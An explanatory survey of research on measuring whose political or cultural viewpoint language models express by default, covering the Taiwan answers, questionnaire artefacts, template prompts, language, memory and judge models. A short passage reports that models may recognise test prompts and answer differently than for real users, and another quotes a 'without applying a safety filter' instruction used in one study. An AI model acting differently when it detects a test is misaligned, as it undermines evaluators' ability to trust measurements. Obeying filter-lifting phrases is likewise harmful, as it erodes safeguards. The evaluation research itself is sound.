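# Measuring whose point of view a language model speaks from by default

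## What it means for a model to speak from a point of view

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it, and its developer then trains it further to answer questions. Two of its answers can contain no false statements and still differ in whose point of view they represent, what they present as settled and which reader they are written for. Researchers study these differences under several names, including political bias, cultural positioning and positionality. Their common aim is to find out what point of view a model's answers reflect when nobody has asked for one.

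Taiwan's status is a clear example. On January 28, 2025, Max Dixon, a doctoral candidate at the University of Portsmouth, asked two chatbots whether Taiwan is a country and reported their answers in *The DeepSeek Doctrine*, published in The Diplomat. The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot called Taiwan an inalienable part of China's territory and added, "We resolutely oppose any form of Taiwan independence." When asked who "we" were, it replied that the word meant the Chinese government and the Chinese people. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which did not use "we", outlined Taiwan's complicated international position and called the island a "de facto independent state" because it has its own government, military and economy.

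Dixon concludes that the ChatGPT answer makes no normative statement about what Taiwan is. That seems too generous. The phrase "de facto" rests on a test of statehood, roughly that a territory is a state in fact if it governs and defends itself, and Beijing does not accept that this test settles anything. Dixon himself names others who talk this way. Tsai Ing-wen said as Taiwan's president that the country was already independent, and a British parliamentary committee argued in 2023 from Taiwan's population, territory, government and foreign relations. But "de facto" is a weaker claim than Tsai's because it leaves legal independence in doubt.

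The two answers are still far from equal. DeepSeek's is written as if by a party to the dispute and dismisses elected Taiwanese politicians as separatists, while a student could learn the competing claims from ChatGPT's. But both answers have a point of view, and a test that only searched for "we" would have detected only DeepSeek's.

### The basic terms

Five terms describe most of the differences between such answers. Each sentence pair below changes only one feature, as far as ordinary English allows.

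| Term | Meaning | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | The side an answer takes on a stated issue: for, against or neutral | "The city should close the bridge to cars." | "The city should keep the bridge open to cars." |
| Frame | A selection and emphasis that defines what the problem is, who caused it and what to do about it | "Rents rose by a tenth after the city turned down new housing." | "Rents rose by a tenth after investors bought up flats." |
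| Presupposition | Something a sentence treats as already agreed, so that it survives when a speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question | "The minister knows that the plan failed." | "The minister thinks that the plan failed." |
| Institutional voice | Speaking as a member or representative of a body such as a state or company | "We oppose the new tariff." | "The government opposes the new tariff." |
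| Default perspective | The viewpoint an answer carries when neither the user nor the operator (the business that deploys the model) has asked for one | "In an emergency, call 911." | "In an emergency in the United States, call 911." |

Both sentences about rent can be true of the same city in the same year, and although neither recommends anything, each suggests a different remedy. Adding "not" to the sentence about the minister shows whether the wording takes the plan's failure for granted. From "The minister does not know that the plan failed", a reader would still infer that it failed, whereas "does not think" leaves open whether it did.

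The emergency number is a different kind of case, because the wording alone cannot show a default. If a user has just written that she lives in Chicago, "call 911" is a good answer. It reveals an assumption only when the user hasn't indicated a country. Such a question is an underspecified prompt, meaning one that omits a detail the model must supply to answer.

None of these terms is meant as a criticism. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), Ilias Chalkidis of the University of Copenhagen writes "stance" where others write "bias". He explains that in the social sciences, bias means a departure from rationality or fairness, and that a position in a live political dispute need not be irrational or unfair.

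### How an answer carries a viewpoint without stating an opinion

A reader can discount an opinion that an answer states outright, but a point of view is harder to discount when the answer states no opinion. Chalkidis listed several ways a text can lean to one side without stating an opinion. He wanted a model to write test questions that leaned as real users' questions do, and loaded vocabulary alone would not achieve that. His instructions named presupposition, adopting a premise (taking one side's framing as the starting point), selective foregrounding (putting one side's facts first), and appealing to an authority that belongs to one side. He meant the list for questions, but it fits answers just as well once the speaker's identity is added.

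A speaker can reveal their position without saying "we". *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) used 4,000 prompts to have five models write interview scripts in which a reporter talks to local people in ten countries. Another model then classified each reporter as an insider or an outsider to the culture. Depending on the model that wrote the scripts, the reporter was classified as an outsider in 5% to 21% of those set in the United States and 73% to 94% of those set in Papua New Guinea. Reporters asked Americans about personal choices and self-reflection, but asked Chinese and Pakistani interviewees about tradition and its conflict with modernity. The scripts show that the choice of questions alone can express a viewpoint, though the percentages are a poor guide to current systems because the models are now old (GPT-4o was the strongest). *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues,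 2026) applies the same distinction to answers to everyday questions from Reddit, and instructs its classifier to judge positioning and ignore whether the answer is correct.

The nouns in an answer often carry unstated assumptions. Human readers in Chalkidis's study took "the severity of climate change" to endorse the view that climate change is severe, although strictly a question about severity leaves the answer open. Names can carry assumptions too. Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature who also tests language models, points out in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) that a statement calling the People's Republic "China" favors one side of Taiwan's domestic debate before any model responds to it, because the constitution of the Republic of China does not use the word that way.

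A model can use cautious wording and still speak from one point of view. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) gave models ambiguous social situations to interpret. In 63 of 72 responses, the model used words such as "maybe" or "it seems" but built the whole response around a single interpretation. A test that counts hedges would wrongly score those responses as open-minded.

A point of view is hardest to detect by fact-checking when it is expressed through the choice and order of facts. OpenAI notes in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), its account of how it tests ChatGPT, that selective evidence and one-sided emphasis can slant an answer even when every fact is right. When its models did show bias, one-sided coverage was among the most common forms, as were opinions stated as the model's own and wording that amplified the user's.

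Finally, an answer can reflect an authority's point of view without citing it. Dixon traced the DeepSeek answer phrase by phrase to China's Foreign Ministry, to a speech by Xi Jinping and to the foreign minister, Wang Yi. The criteria in the ChatGPT answer overlap with those of the British parliamentary committee. In both cases, a reader who did not know the originals would have taken the wording for the chatbot's own summary.

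### Default in which setting?

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, describe a model's default perspective as built up in layers from the text the model learned from, later training, the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the conversation), the application around the model and the conversation itself. A change in any layer can shift the default even when the user's question stays the same, so the default is not a fixed property of the model like its size.

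In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models two questionnaires from human psychology with no system prompt. On average, the models rated the world as less good and less safe than a sample of 5,171 adults did. They also compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after its developer trained it to be an assistant. The earlier version scored within the human range on both scales, and the later version scored below it. This suggests that the later training lowered the scores, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish that. The researchers also tried one-sentence system prompts. "You are a tax accountant" hardly changed ratings of how good or safe the world is, but on a broader survey of worldviews it moved answers towards hierarchical authority and a human-centred view of nature, even though the prompt didn't ask for a political outlook.

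Longer instructions have a much larger effect on a model's answers. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) put 70 political statements to seven models, both without a persona and under twelve ideological personas, and collected 63,700 responses. The persona accounted for about 88% of the variance on economic questions and 93% on social ones, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3%. In a study they cite, Sakhawat and colleagues held the persona fixed, varied the wording of the questionnaire, and found that the model accounted for more than 90%. These results are compatible because a share of variance depends on what the experimenter chose to vary, and Bućan and colleagues say they picked personas to span the political space. Their design is a perspective-taking probe, a test that asks a model to answer from, or choose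 between, named viewpoints and compares the result with its default.

Ordinary users talk to models under system prompts they don't see. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that the system prompt on its Claude.ai website adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation. Someone who tests the same model through its API, without that prompt, may be measuring a default that no visitor to the website encounters.

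The language and script of a prompt can also affect the point of view a model speaks from. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Ko put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and in English. He counts 15 models as inconsistent between the languages. His own pass marks suggest a lower number, since four models got identical results in both, but most did differ. In a later study, he asked a model from the American company NVIDIA whether the statement "Taiwan is part of the PRC" is true. The model answered "yes" with probability 0.91 when the statement was written in the Simplified characters of mainland China, and 0.06 when the same words were written in the Traditional characters of Taiwan. These results fit an explanation in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) that a prompt in a given language draws on the evidence and framings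 common in that part of the training text. Turkish and Greek questions about the Aegean islands, for example, may each bring out that country's own case. Ko's later result suggests that script alone can have this effect.

The last layer is what the system has stored about the person asking. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up ChatGPT accounts that held a few typical Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. The opinions were stored either as custom instructions or in the chatbot's memory. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. Answers for the Republican profile mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers for the Democratic profile mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. The study is small and mostly qualitative, but it complicates the definition,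 because the users had stated views without asking for answers to match. By the definition used here, those answers were still defaults, but specific to each account.

### Whether an answer can be neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no setting makes a model politically neutral. Moderate views are also a political position, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality ranks tolerance and civility above other values. Nobody could confirm that a model was neutral either, because confirming neutral effects would require knowing all the consequences, and confirming neutral intent would require access to the decision-maker's mind. They also describe practical obstacles, such as slanted training data and the randomness of responses, which can make a model that is even-handed on average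 lopsided in a particular answer.

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished several kinds of neutrality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) summarises him as saying that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect cannot all hold at once, and that neutrality of effect is impossible. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question about a referendum treats both camps alike, but its refusals still benefit whichever camp gains from a poorly informed public.

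Murray-Rust and colleagues take this objection further, arguing that bias is always relative to some standard, even an unstated one. The law can supply that standard when software screens job applicants, but nothing does when a model explains history to a teenager, so it is better to ask what point of view the explanation comes from.

In *Justice After Identity* (2026), Neuman proposes, more hopefully, that a model might speak from everywhere, because it contains representations of many social identities and inhabits none of them. Neuman acknowledges that the model may only average its sources or repeat the outlook of the institutions that wrote most of them. Murray-Rust and colleagues answer that a particular company filtered this "everywhere" from a particular body of text, so the model still speaks from somewhere in particular. Ko's result on scripts also counts against the idea, because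 a view from everywhere should not swing from 0.06 to 0.91 with the style of the characters. The result looks more like several local views, with the prompt selecting among them.

Others think the impossibility of neutrality matters less than it sounds. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Although their paper's title calls neutrality impossible, Fisher and colleagues build on Raz's view and describe eight ways to approximate it. These include refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable views, labelling an answer's slant, and keeping models with different leanings in use. Each has a drawback. For example, refusing is safe but unhelpful, and presenting all reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable.

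OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, and it scores answers to about 500 prompts from 0 to 1 on five kinds of political bias. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. But even the reference answers that OpenAI created to illustrate the standard score above zero, so it has no example of a fully objective answer.

The two camps agree that no model can be perfectly neutral, but they differ over what a falling score means. OpenAI's 30% improvement is real relative to the company's own rules for model behaviour, applied to topics it took from American party platforms and culture-war questions. The claim is defensible if it includes those conditions, because an outsider can then check it or reject the standard. An unqualified claim that a model is neutral can't be tested. Anthropic concedes as much, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025),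 acknowledging that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

### What a score has to get right

The "something" in that claim is the reference point, meaning the population, text or rule against which a perspective counts as a departure. In Ko's bilingual benchmark, the reference point is unusually easy to see. An answer passes only if it acknowledges the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan), and a polite refusal to discuss the topic counts as soft censorship. An official in Beijing would write the opposite rule, but the scores are still usable if readers treat them as distance from one government's position.

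Most studies now use a judge model, a language model that grades the answers of the model being tested. Judge models make large studies affordable, but they have their own point of view. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Anthropic's usual Claude graders with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The graders disagreed most about answers from Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was pleasant in tone but did not do what the user asked.

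Disagreement of that sort is a problem of reliability, the extent to which a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it or when another judge makes it. Construct validity, by contrast, is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is said to measure. Ko found a validity problem in his own earlier rules, which search for phrases typical of Beijing's position. The rules failed some of the models closest to Taiwan's position, mostly because those models reported or denied Beijing's claim. For example, "Beijing calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China" contains the same forbidden words as a direct claim that it is one.

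A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Chalkidis had three judge models, one each from China, Europe and the United States, rate answers to fill-in-the-blank questions and to more natural questions that a model had written, on a scale from −2 to +2. The judges agreed more on the fill-in-the-blank set (0.91 against 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). But on climate change, where a negative score means a lean towards urgent action, answers to supposedly neutral requests for information averaged −1.63 with the fill-in-the-blank wording and −0.39 with the natural wording. Since the model, the topic and the judges were the same, much of the lean that the judges consistently found in the answers had come from the questions.

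## Choosing prompts that reveal the default

To measure a model's default perspective, an evaluator has to prompt it, and almost anything in the prompt can change the answer. The table lists seven choices and what each setting measures. The better setting depends on the evaluator's purpose. Someone who wants to know what ChatGPT's users read needs different settings from someone who wants to compare models on equal terms.

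| Choice | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire or open question | Questionnaire: which of a few fixed options the model picks | Open question: what position, if any, the model takes in its own words |
| Template or realistic request | Template: how answers differ when only the topic changes | Realistic request: how the model answers something a user might type |
| Task type | Writing a text: what the model puts in the user's mouth | Giving information or an opinion: what the model tells the user |
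| Language | One language: the default for people who write in it | Several languages: how far the default depends on the language |
| System prompt | None: the model that software developers rent | The product's own: the model that visitors meet |
| Memory | Off: the answer for a near-stranger | On: the answer for one particular person |
| Search | Off: what the model retained from training | On: the same, plus the pages it retrieves |

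### Questionnaires and open questions

Questionnaires are popular because they are easy to run. Every model gets the same items, answers each with a single letter and receives a score on a familiar scale. The best known is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that asks people how far they agree or disagree with 62 propositions. It scores them from −10 to +10 on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers have repeatedly found that language models score in the left-libertarian quadrant.

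Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested how much that result depends on how the questions are asked. They gave the quiz to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Each model took it in 300 configurations, which varied the language (14 in all), the introduction, the wording of the instructions, and the order and labels of the options. The larger models leaned left and libertarian on average, which matches the usual finding. But changing only the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and changing the instructions or option labels moved it too. The score from a single run therefore reflects these choices as well as any lean the model has.

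The scoring can also assign a political position to answers that don't depend on the questions. Debevc and colleagues worked out the quiz's hidden weights by submitting 372 random answer sheets, and found that a model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks firmly authoritarian. The economic score is zero because disagreement counts as left-wing on nine of the 18 economic items and right-wing on the other nine, so the effects cancel. On the social axis, disagreement counts as authoritarian on 31 items and libertarian on only 12.

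A tester can remove this effect by reversing the options and their labels and averaging the results, as Debevc and colleagues did. But a model that picks at random, or by position, then scores zero on both axes, as a moderate would. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near zero, so it would look centrist on a chart. Half of its individual answers pointed towards the libertarian left, as expected by chance, compared with about 70% for the 27B version.

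Instructions that push a model to answer can also change its answer. One of the introductions told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, this instruction was associated with scores 0.59 to 3.12 points more authoritarian across all 12 model variants. A tester who adds such an instruction to avoid refusals is no longer measuring the default.

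Open questions can give different results from multiple-choice ones. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) put political questions to models in both formats. For seven open-weight models, the multiple-choice and written answers fell on the same side of the scale in only 70.6% of matched cases. Since users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", the written answers are the better guide to what users see, but they are harder to score and vary more from one run to the next.

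### Templates and realistic requests

Testers can create open questions from a template, such as "Write an essay about X", which lets them change the topic while keeping the rest of the request fixed. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built the templates in *IssueBench* from real conversations. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chatbot logs, discarded those that weren't in English or were plainly irrelevant, and used GPT-4 to pick out about 32,100 that touched on politics. They then grouped similar messages and reviewed the groups by hand, which left 212 issues, ranging from the legalisation of marijuana to the Yugoslav Wars.

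About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the topic in each with a blank and removed any words that gave the request a slant, but kept the original spelling and punctuation. This produced 3,916 distinct templates, including "write me a poeem about", followed by the blank. Each of the 212 issues had a neutral wording, a positive one ("being a good idea") and a negative one ("being a bad idea"). Combining every wording with every template gives 2,490,576 prompts. The researchers' own experiments used a sample of 1,000 templates, or 636,000 prompts.

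The published study covers ten models. For the earlier version, which has the detailed counts, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in November 2024. They counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half its answers to the neutral wording fell into the same category. Every model had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of 212. Its usual stance was neutral on 69 of those and mostly positive or mostly negative on the other 111. Few people would object to some of these 111 stances, such as its opposition to domestic violence, but others, such as its support for gender-inclusive language, are actively disputed.

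The models closely resembled one another and differed most on two topics about China. Qwen, a Chinese model, was often neutral about China's internet restrictions and mostly positive about its political system, while the others leaned negative. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues for which the researchers had American voters' views. Those voters were volunteers on a political website, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole. The models are also two years old, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

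Chalkidis also graded whole answers but doubted the templates. He compared them with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing 20 real prompts on each topic. The six topics were immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three conflicts: Israel–Palestine, Russia–Ukraine, and the United States and Israel against Iran. Each method supplied 2,700 prompts, which asked for a piece of writing, information or an opinion. A third were neutral and the rest leaned to one side or the other. He used real prompts only as a standard of realism because they covered the topics too unevenly, with just four in the chat logs about the conflict with Iran.

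If both sets of prompts were neutral, they should have produced similar answers. For GPT 5.4 mini, the answers differed by an average of 0.42 points on a five-point stance scale from −2 to +2, across 18 settings (six topics times three tasks). Answers to the templates averaged 0.48 points from neutral, and answers to the model-written prompts averaged 0.07. The templates gave the more lopsided result in 14 of the 18 settings. Climate change and Ukraine accounted for 85% of the total gap. The gap for climate writing (−1.56 with the templates and −0.06 with the model-written prompts) was even larger than the gap for climate information (−1.63 and −0.39).

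The lean came from the phrase inserted into the templates. That phrase has to name the topic, fit grammatically into 50 different templates and become one-sided when the tester adds a few words. Little other than a noun phrase can do all this, and a noun phrase can easily presuppose something. The neutral climate phrase was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response". According to Chalkidis, the model treated it as asserting that the effects are severe, although he meant to leave that open. He had already dropped a version containing the word "severity", which produced an even stronger lean. For Ukraine, the phrase was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", and the model answered as if the prompt presupposed that the invasion was unjustified. When Chalkidis added "being justified" to express the pro-Russian position, the answers to requests for information and opinions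 were still substantially pro-Ukrainian.

The −0.39 may not be the model's true position on climate change, because one model wrote all the natural prompts and its imitations of a neutral person have their own patterns. Chalkidis also tested only two models, GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, and doesn't expect the gap to be the same size in others.

### Prompts that look like tests

Another weakness of templates is that models can distinguish them from real requests, and a model that detects a test may answer differently than it would for a user. Chalkidis asked three people and three models to rank sets of three prompts (one real, one templated, one model-written) by how likely a person would be to type them.

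| Share of sets in which each prompt ranked first | Real | Templated | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.2% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Models | 39.5% | 15.5% | 45.0% |

The models also agreed with one another much more than the people did (0.65 against 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement).

It isn't settled why models are better at this than people. The most likely reason is that templates follow a formula, and models have probably seen a lot of formulaic test material in training, whereas most people have never read a benchmark. But both groups also received guidelines that listed survey-like phrasing as a clue, and the models may have applied the list more consistently than the people, whom Chalkidis encouraged to follow their instincts. He had models rank prompts but did not test whether recognising a template changes a model's answer, so evaluators should treat recognition as a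 reason to prefer natural prompts, but not as an explanation for the 0.42 points.

### What the user asks the model to do

Requests for one-sided writing mostly measure compliance, since a model that writes a speech against climate regulation when asked is following instructions. On the model-written climate prompts, GPT 5.4 mini's lean averaged −1.98 when users wanted a text favouring urgent action and +1.00 when they wanted the opposite. When users with the same two slants asked for information instead, the averages were −0.78 and −0.02.

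When a prompt asks for a particular stance, a model's default can still show in how fully it complies. In IssueBench's 2025 results, GPT-4o-mini wrote positively about 167 of 212 issues when asked to, but on 77 of those it usually added points against. The more uniformly positive its answers to the neutral wording of an issue, the less often it wrote a wholly negative text on request (correlation −0.65).

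Requests for information and requests for an opinion reveal more about what the model itself puts forward, but the two are hard to tell apart. Chalkidis's human annotators almost always recognised a writing request, but they often mistook a request for an opinion for a request for information. "Is mass immigration generally beneficial to the host country?" could reasonably be either. Two teams that draw this line differently will report different leans for information requests from the same prompts and answers.

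### A default or an echo of the user

People tend to use their own political side's words, so a realistic prompt can easily hint at the user's views. If the answer then leans the same way, the tester may have measured the model's tendency to mirror people instead of its default. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call this tendency ideological mimicry. They preregistered their predictions, then tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Their neutral baseline came from national election surveys. They then added one of three signals: a contested term ("undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants"), a premise that favoured one side, or a short biography of the user.

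All three changed the answers. Swapping the terms shifted the average stance by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and swapping the premises shifted it by 1.14. Swapping only the terms made open-weight models change sides in 16.9% of matched pairs and closed models in 4.2%. The closed models varied widely. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while two others did so in at most 0.9%. The effect of premises is less clear-cut, because the two premises in the multiple-choice version were different statements, and a model could agree with both without changing its mind. Contested terms aren't exact synonyms either, but swapping them makes a fairer comparison.

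The biographies had a strong effect only when they stated the user's politics. The gap between answers to self-described liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education made little difference, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This refines the result of an earlier MIT study of election answers, in which statements such as "I am a Democrat" and "I am Hispanic" swayed models to varying degrees (Fortune, 2025).

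Mirroring and defaults also interact. Signals from one side moved answers an average of 0.74 points from the baseline, compared with 0.23 for signals from the other side. Chalkidis saw a similar asymmetry in GPT 5.4 mini, which moved towards users who favoured more immigration but stayed close to neutral with those who wanted less. A single leading question can't separate the two tendencies, so a tester needs a neutral version and a matched pair that leans in opposite directions. If the answers to the pair fall on opposite sides of neutral, the model is mostly following the user. If both fall on the same side, they reveal a default.

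Testers should also check which answers are missing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the biography prompts, and it failed more often when the user was conservative. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left it out of that comparison because the remaining answers would have distorted the results.

### Language and system prompt

The language effect in the Political Compass study was modest compared with Ko's results on Taiwan, where a change of script reversed the answer. Averaging probably explains the difference. A score built from 62 propositions can hide a large swing on one of them, so a broad questionnaire is poorly suited to finding a default that appears only in one language. Debevc and colleagues also caution against reading the shifts as cultural reasoning. Models playing a left-libertarian stayed closer to the left-libertarian corner than to its opposite in every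 language, which suggests one shared set of associations that translation shifts only slightly.

Language is not always the main influence. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026), a bilingual comparison, found that a model's origin predicted bias on American governance and foreign policy better than language did. Evaluators should therefore report each language separately and not treat an English result as the model's default in every language.

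Chalkidis used models through an API, the interface for software developers, without the system prompt and tools that a product adds. That setting suits a comparison of prompts because nothing else changes, but it is less suited to claims about chatbot users. An outside tester usually can't reproduce every layer of a product, so the surest way to include them all is to test the product itself.

### Memory and search

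A test run with ChatGPT's memory on includes a profile of the user that neither the user nor the tester wrote. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. About half of the entries contained psychological insights about the user.

In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project measured how such profiles affect political answers. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections, the project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1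 then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

The repetition is the best part of the design. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so a memory-on answer might differ from a memory-off answer by chance. Asking twice in the same setting shows how large those chance differences are. On average, a memory-on and a memory-off answer differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two memory-off answers did, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

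The first result shows only that the ratings were further apart, although the project describes it as more partisan slant. In one of its examples, a Republican in Ohio got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on, so memory removed a slant. In another, a Democrat in Michigan got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democrat, rated −3, with memory on. The average effect is small, and the project calls its analysis preliminary. Answers with memory off aren't fully anonymous, since the model often still has access to the user's name and approximate location.

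Memory seems to have changed mainly the emphasis of the answers. The project found no substantial differences in tone or sources, although answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage Tameez (2026) quotes in Nieman Lab. The shift is far smaller than the one Macmillan-Scott and colleagues produced by telling the model a user's ideology. The two studies used different models, questions and scales, but a stated biography looks like a poor substitute for real memory.

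The judges found a recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. In the same election season, the research studio Convovo told models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and not to hedge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that a test through the API doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That objection is fair, but the wording of the question matters at least as much, because Convovo measured which party's candidate each model picks when it has to choose, while the Princeton project measured what models tell people who ask for advice.

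Convovo's models could also search the web, which makes it harder to identify the source of the lean. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts or pages from X in 41%. Those pages may have pushed Grok towards Republicans, or it may have searched for pages that suited a choice it would have made anyway. Running the same questions with search off would help separate these explanations.

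## Separating point of view from factual accuracy

A fact-check can't detect slant in a model's choice of facts. Suppose a user asks whether a city should close a bridge to cars. An answer that mentions cleaner air, quieter streets and fewer accidents but omits longer ambulance journeys would still pass a fact-check.

A measure of point of view can fail in the opposite way, by penalising a correct answer. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). A chatbot that says Russia was responsible is agreeing with the Ukrainian government. A judge model that rates only which side an answer favours could reasonably call this answer pro-Ukrainian. A developer who trained the chatbot until its answers were rated neutral would have taught it to be vague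 about who fired the shells.

A score of zero is a sensible target only where the evidence leaves a matter open. Who damaged the monastery is a question of fact, but whether other countries should send Ukraine more air defences depends partly on values. Many questions involve both facts and values. Evaluators therefore need to score accuracy and point of view separately, and should decide which parts of a question have a correct answer before they read any responses.

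### Wording and the choice of facts

Research on newspapers distinguishes slant in how a text says things from slant in what it includes. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) introduced BASIL, a collection of 300 news articles. It covers 100 events from 2010 to 2019, with one article per event from each of Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Annotators, who didn't know which outlet had published which article, marked every passage likely to change a reader's feelings about one of the main people or parties in the story.

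The researchers use "lexical bias" to mean slant in the wording, which an editor can usually remove without changing the content. Informational bias is in the content itself, when a tangential, speculative or background detail sways the reader. The annotators marked 1,727 passages, 1,249 (72%) for informational bias and 478 for lexical bias.

One of the Fox articles covers Democratic presidential candidates who demanded the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. It says that they "wasted no time", a phrase an editor could cut. It also mentions that several of them used petitions for the report's release to collect supporters' email addresses. Rewording wouldn't remove that slant, because it comes from including the detail, which would be harmless in an article about campaign methods. Almost half of the informational bias was inside quotations, so an article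 can be slanted even if the journalist's own wording is neutral.

BASIL's informational category covers speculation as well as the choice of true facts. One example of speculation is the Huffington Post's line that Democrats wanted access "before President Donald Trump has a chance to interfere". For language models, it is cleaner to count speculation as an unsupported claim in the accuracy score and to reserve "selection slant" for true statements.

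The annotators often disagreed. Before they discussed their work, the overlap between their marked passages was 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias, where 1 means identical. Some had marked a politician's policy as negative because they disliked it. They also disagreed about whether a detail was relevant background or a way of swaying the reader, and settled this by checking the other two articles on the event. If another outlet had included the detail, it was probably relevant. The comparison helped because a single text doesn't show what its author left out.

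Automated detectors still have this problem. In *MABPD* (2026), several models debate whether an article is biased. The system missed 341 biased articles in a set of 4,121. When the researchers examined 100 of the misses, they attributed 46 to omission, 32 to one-sided choice of sources and 22 to subtle framing. A model that relies on its memory may be unable to identify which fact is missing. Better instructions help only partly. The judge's guidelines in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) define cherry-picking, missing context and one-sided attention to successes or failures, but a judge that sees only the answer must still identify the missing facts without a reference.

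### Scoring truth and slant on the same answer

The simplest design gives each answer separate scores for accuracy and slant. The evaluator splits the answer into individual claims and checks each one against a source chosen in advance. A judge then rates the slant of the whole answer under separate instructions, without seeing the fact-check results, because seeing errors may make the judge read the rest of the answer less charitably.

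Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, measured both the point of view and the factual accuracy of the summaries that web browsers generate for news pages. They opened 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets in each of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, and saved the resulting 41,331 summaries. GPT-5.5 labelled each sentence of a summary as supported by the article, contradicted by it or impossible to verify from it. GPT-5.2 rated the articles and summaries for ideological slant, from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right).

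In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% could not be checked against the article, often because the browser had added background information, which tended to be correct. On average, the summaries were also less slanted than the articles, though the browsers differed.

| Browser | Sentences supported by the article | Left-leaning articles given a more neutral summary | Right-leaning articles given a more neutral summary |
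|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 34% | 53% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 21% | 19% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 30% | 28% |

Edge was the most accurate browser but the least even-handed. It was about as accurate for left-leaning outlets (88.5%) as for right-leaning ones (88.0%), so someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed that it toned down right-leaning articles far more often. Chrome made the most unsupported statements but treated the two sides about equally.

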